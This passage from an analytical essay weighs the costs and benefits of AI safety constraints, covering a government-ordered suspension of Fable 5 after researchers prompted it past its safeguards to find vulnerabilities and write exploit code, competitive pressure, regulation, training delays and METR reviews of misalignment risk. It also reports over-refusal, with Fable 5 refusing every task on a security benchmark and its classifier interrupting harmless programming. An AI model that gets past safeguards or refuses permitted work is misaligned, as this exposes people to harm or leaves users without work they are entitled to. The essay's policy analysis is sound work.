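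The rule also adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are. Suppose a block on virology questions costs 1,000 virologists $2,000 each and makes ten million other people safer by an amount worth $1 each. The gains total $10 million and the losses $2 million, so the block passes. The virologists are still worse off. The people who gain could afford to compensate them, but the rule doesn't require them to. A developer could reduce the unfairness by charging virologists less or by vetting them for fuller access.

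The party that decides may also bear little of the resulting harm or inconvenience. A developer earns the revenue from releasing a model, but bankruptcy limits its losses, so it would pay for only part of a catastrophe. Conversely, a developer that fears bad publicity may block harmless requests too readily, because its users bear most of the inconvenience. Accountability helps here because a regulator or the public can ask the developer to justify why a particular group should bear the harm or inconvenience, and nobody could learn that from total harms and benefits.

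### When being able to do less is an advantage

Grace (2026), in *When will AI surpass us at being limited?*, argues that being less capable is sometimes better, whereas the discussion so far has counted everything a constraint takes away as a loss. The familiar example is a negotiation, where being unable to give something can help because the other side can't press you for it.

The same is true of promises. A traveller stranded in the desert might promise to pay a driver once they reach town. A driver who expects the traveller to break that promise has no reason to stop. A traveller who can't bear to break a promise has fewer options in town, but gets the ride. Grace argues that a creature with every option always open would find it harder to commit itself, and so would miss out on what other people give only to those who can.

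Grace describes three other advantages of being limited:

- Most people can't fully control their faces, so others can see something of what they think and feel.
- Someone who has been kind for five years probably can't switch to an entirely different character tomorrow.
- A person who doesn't know how to hack your accounts may be a more desirable accountant than an AI system that does.

A firm might have to choose between two AI agents. The first can do all 100 of the firm's tasks, but the firm is afraid of what it might do and gives it only 20. The second has no access to payments and can do only 70, but the firm trusts it with 60 of them. The firm therefore gets three times as much work from the second agent, even though that agent can do less.

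The advantage depends on other people being able to verify the limit. An engineer can confirm that an agent has no password for the payment system. Nobody yet has a comparable way to confirm that training has made a model unwilling to steal, so people have less reason to trust that unwillingness, even if it is real. The advantage also comes only from limiting abilities that other people have reason to fear. Grace's examples are lying smoothly, switching between personalities and hacking. A virologist won't value a model more because it refuses questions about viruses. Grace knows of no case where a creature alone in the universe would be better off being less capable, which fits the earlier example of the diner with the whole menu.

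### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 shows what users would lose because of the safeguards if they could otherwise have the same model without them, but that option was not available in June 2026.

Anthropic released both models on June 9. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. According to Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), which relays *Wall Street Journal* reporting, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted the US Treasury Secretary. On the evening of June 12, the government used export controls to order Anthropic to block every foreign national from using the models, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everybody.

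Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming more often.

For 19 days, the public's alternative to a more tightly restricted Fable 5 was no access to the model. Suppose a regular user loses 5% of sessions to the fallback model, the upper limit of Anthropic's figure at launch. That is about 18 days' worth of sessions a year, so the suspension took away about as much use of Fable 5 as a year of safeguards. In both cases the user could fall back on Opus 4.8, since Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout.

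A stricter safeguard might therefore save more days of use than it loses by preventing a shutdown, even if it did nothing else. If it diverts another 1% of sessions, users lose the equivalent of 3.65 days a year. To make up for that, it has to lower the yearly chance of a 19-day suspension by 3.65/19, or about 19 percentage points, which is a lot unless suspensions are likely. A programmer who loses another 5% of sessions loses about 18 days a year, so the safeguard would have to prevent a suspension that was almost certain to happen.

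It is doubtful whether the government should have issued the order at all. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It described the vulnerabilities as minor, relatively simple and already known, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. In the company's later tests, every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an exploit. *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports the company's view that a flaw of this kind should not trigger a commercial blackout.

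If that is right, p₀ and p₁ were nearly equal, because an attacker who lost Fable 5 could get the same help elsewhere. In that case, the order prevented almost no harm while heavily burdening users. Anthropic was defending its own product and stood to lose money, but it also reports that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

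On the first evening, the officials may not have known whether the technique opened up Mythos 5's more dangerous abilities. A short suspension while somebody checked would have been defensible, because a government can reverse a suspension but not a successful attack on a power grid. This argument is much weaker for a suspension of nearly three weeks, since testers could compare Fable 5's answers with those of weaker models.

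Anthropic had little chance to contest an order that came with no explanation of what was wrong. A forum needs a standard to judge by, and none existed for how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a bypass on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. Under a standard like this, the government might have asked for a correction and left the model running.

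Settling the matter left programmers worse off. The new classifier probably improved security very little, but it made the models acceptable to the government again. Users outside the United States had the most to gain from that but had no say in either decision.

### Rivals who do not pay

A developer that restricts its model may lose customers to one that doesn't. Suppose two companies each earn $10 billion a year from similar models. Adopting a safeguard costs a company $1 billion in sales that its rival doesn't gain, plus another $4 billion from customers who switch if the rival has no safeguard. A company that adopts the safeguard alone therefore loses $5 billion, but if both adopt it, each loses only $1 billion. Each might accept a loss of $1 billion but not $5 billion, in which case neither will adopt the safeguard alone.

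A higher safety tax creates a stronger incentive to proceed without the safety method, which Dung and Mai count among the ways safety methods in general can fail. People inside the industry describe the same pressure. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own.

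Customers who switch can also take the danger with them. If a share m of the people who would misuse a model can get the same help from a rival, the rule becomes

(1 − m) × (p₀ − p₁) × H > B.

A safeguard that would prevent $40 million of expected harm and costs users $10 million stops being worthwhile when m, the share of that harm that moves to rival products, exceeds 75%. People who want to do harm may be more willing than ordinary customers to accept an unfamiliar product, so m could be larger than the share of customers who leave. But m will be small when the restricted model can do something no rival can. Restricting Mythos 5's ability to turn Firefox flaws into working attacks, for example, protects people at least until another developer's model can do the same.

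This objection applies more strongly to some constraints than to others. The accountancy firm benefits from approvals whatever its competitors' agents are doing, because the approvals protect its own clients' records. A hospital benefits in the same way from buying a model that flags its guesses. In these cases the customer bears the drawbacks of the constraint but also gets most of the benefit, and may pay more for the constrained product. Refusing to help strangers build weapons is different, because the customer gives something up and other people are safer.

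Politicians apply the argument to national competitiveness. *Supremacy or Restraint?*, an essay from July 2026, quotes David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March, as writing that "Woke lobotomized models are the enemy of American competitiveness." The essay interprets this as a complaint about models that refuse too much. It adds that Fable 5 refused every task on one private security benchmark.

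"Lobotomized" is a poor description of Fable 5, because it suggests that the model has lost its intelligence, and Fable 5 scored within half a point of Mythos 5 on repairing ordinary software. The complaint is fairer for security research, where American professionals did get a weaker product. "Woke", though, usually refers to a political slant, which a developer could remove without unblocking any questions about nerve agents. The slogan therefore lumps together constraints that have very different effects on what a model can do.

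Sacks also opposes restricting the alternatives. The essay reports that on a podcast in July he called possible government action against open-source models "a tragic mistake", arguing that American developers need access to everything in the public domain. He accused Anthropic of wanting to avoid competition. Users can download an open model such as the Chinese Kimi K3 and run it on their own machines, where no developer can add a classifier or withdraw access. As long as such models are nearly as good as the restricted ones, m stays high for many kinds of misuse.

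*Supremacy or Restraint?* argues that competition forced Anthropic to relax its filters. Claude Opus 5 was released in July, within days of a strong Chinese model, and its filters intervened about 85% less often than Fable 5's. The timing is weak evidence, because Opus 5 is also less capable than Fable 5 in the dangerous areas and so needs less filtering.

**Common rules** would address the two-company problem because neither company could win customers by leaving out the safeguard. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has. He would also limit how quickly companies can use new models to build better ones, and let the government block a model that poses an unacceptable risk.

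In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that regulation can change which behaviour the market rewards, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A leading company has an obvious interest in rules that preserve its lead. This is a reason for legislators to write the rules themselves and check whether each one reduces a risk or only makes it harder to enter the market, rather than a reason to have no rules.

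American rules would not bind Chinese developers. Leavy (2026) makes this objection in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei himself thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He proposes combining domestic limits with controls on exports to China and talks with its government. Whether that would be enough depends on how long a slowdown would have to last.

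Liability makes an unrestricted rival pay for some of the harm it causes, which reduces its advantage. Amodei wants companies to be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every regulation, which is a less demanding standard than strict liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but thinks it isn't enough alone, because the incentives are misaligned. Bankruptcy also limits how much a company can be made to pay, and a victim may have no practical way to sue a foreign developer that gave its model away.

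**Lowering the cost** of a safeguard doesn't require anyone else's agreement. If better training data cut the two companies' losses from a safeguard by 90%, the one that acted alone would lose $0.5 billion instead of $5 billion. Some remedies for the safety tax come close to this. They can't help where the constraint works by withholding something valuable, such as answers to dual-use questions in virology.

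### What a six-week delay buys

Safety work can also delay a developer's next model. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights from theft. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision.

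This is a time-to-deployment tax in Leike's sense, and Amodei calls it "very substantial". Six weeks is 12% to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese companies. Investors don't seem to have been alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. But ABC News doesn't give a cause for the rise, and one day's trading in a company that had been listed for less than two weeks is weak evidence.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research would continue during the delay.

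Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making models more capable. Lifland's group expects that continuing this practice would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei suggests a law might require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

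Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days, and the 60-day wait by 126. During each wait, researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The calculation uses the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so it doesn't independently confirm Lifland's figures. Even 126 days is only about a third of a year, much less than the "extra year or two" Amodei hoped for in his September essay. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than any American lead could cover, and wants companies to pause while governments negotiate an international agreement.

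The delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same date, if six weeks of work stops a rival or a criminal from stealing the next model. Nobody outside Anthropic can measure how much the work improves security. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, wondered whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have moved on to later stages anyway.

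Another reader explained why Anthropic might slow down but not stop. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic leads and only 60% if somebody else does. Stopping alone then looks like a bad bet. The same numbers can show how much slowing is worthwhile. If extra care raises Anthropic's own chance of success to 84%, and q is the added chance that a less careful rival takes the lead, the delay is worth it when

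84(1 − q) + 60q > 80,

so q must be below one in six. A delay of six weeks could well meet that condition, and one of two years probably would not. The calculation depends heavily on the 20-point gap between Anthropic and its rivals, which every company is likely to estimate in its own favour.

An outside review of Anthropic's safety gives limited support for such a gap. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".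 The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

If METR is right, constraints may have prevented little of this kind of harm so far, because the models couldn't have done much of it anyway. Developers could still be right to spend as much as they do on safety, because limited capability protects people only until the models improve, and they are improving quickly. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was increasing its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Alignment and security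 take months to improve, so a developer should decide how much to spend on them based on how likely harm is from the model it will have when the work is finished.
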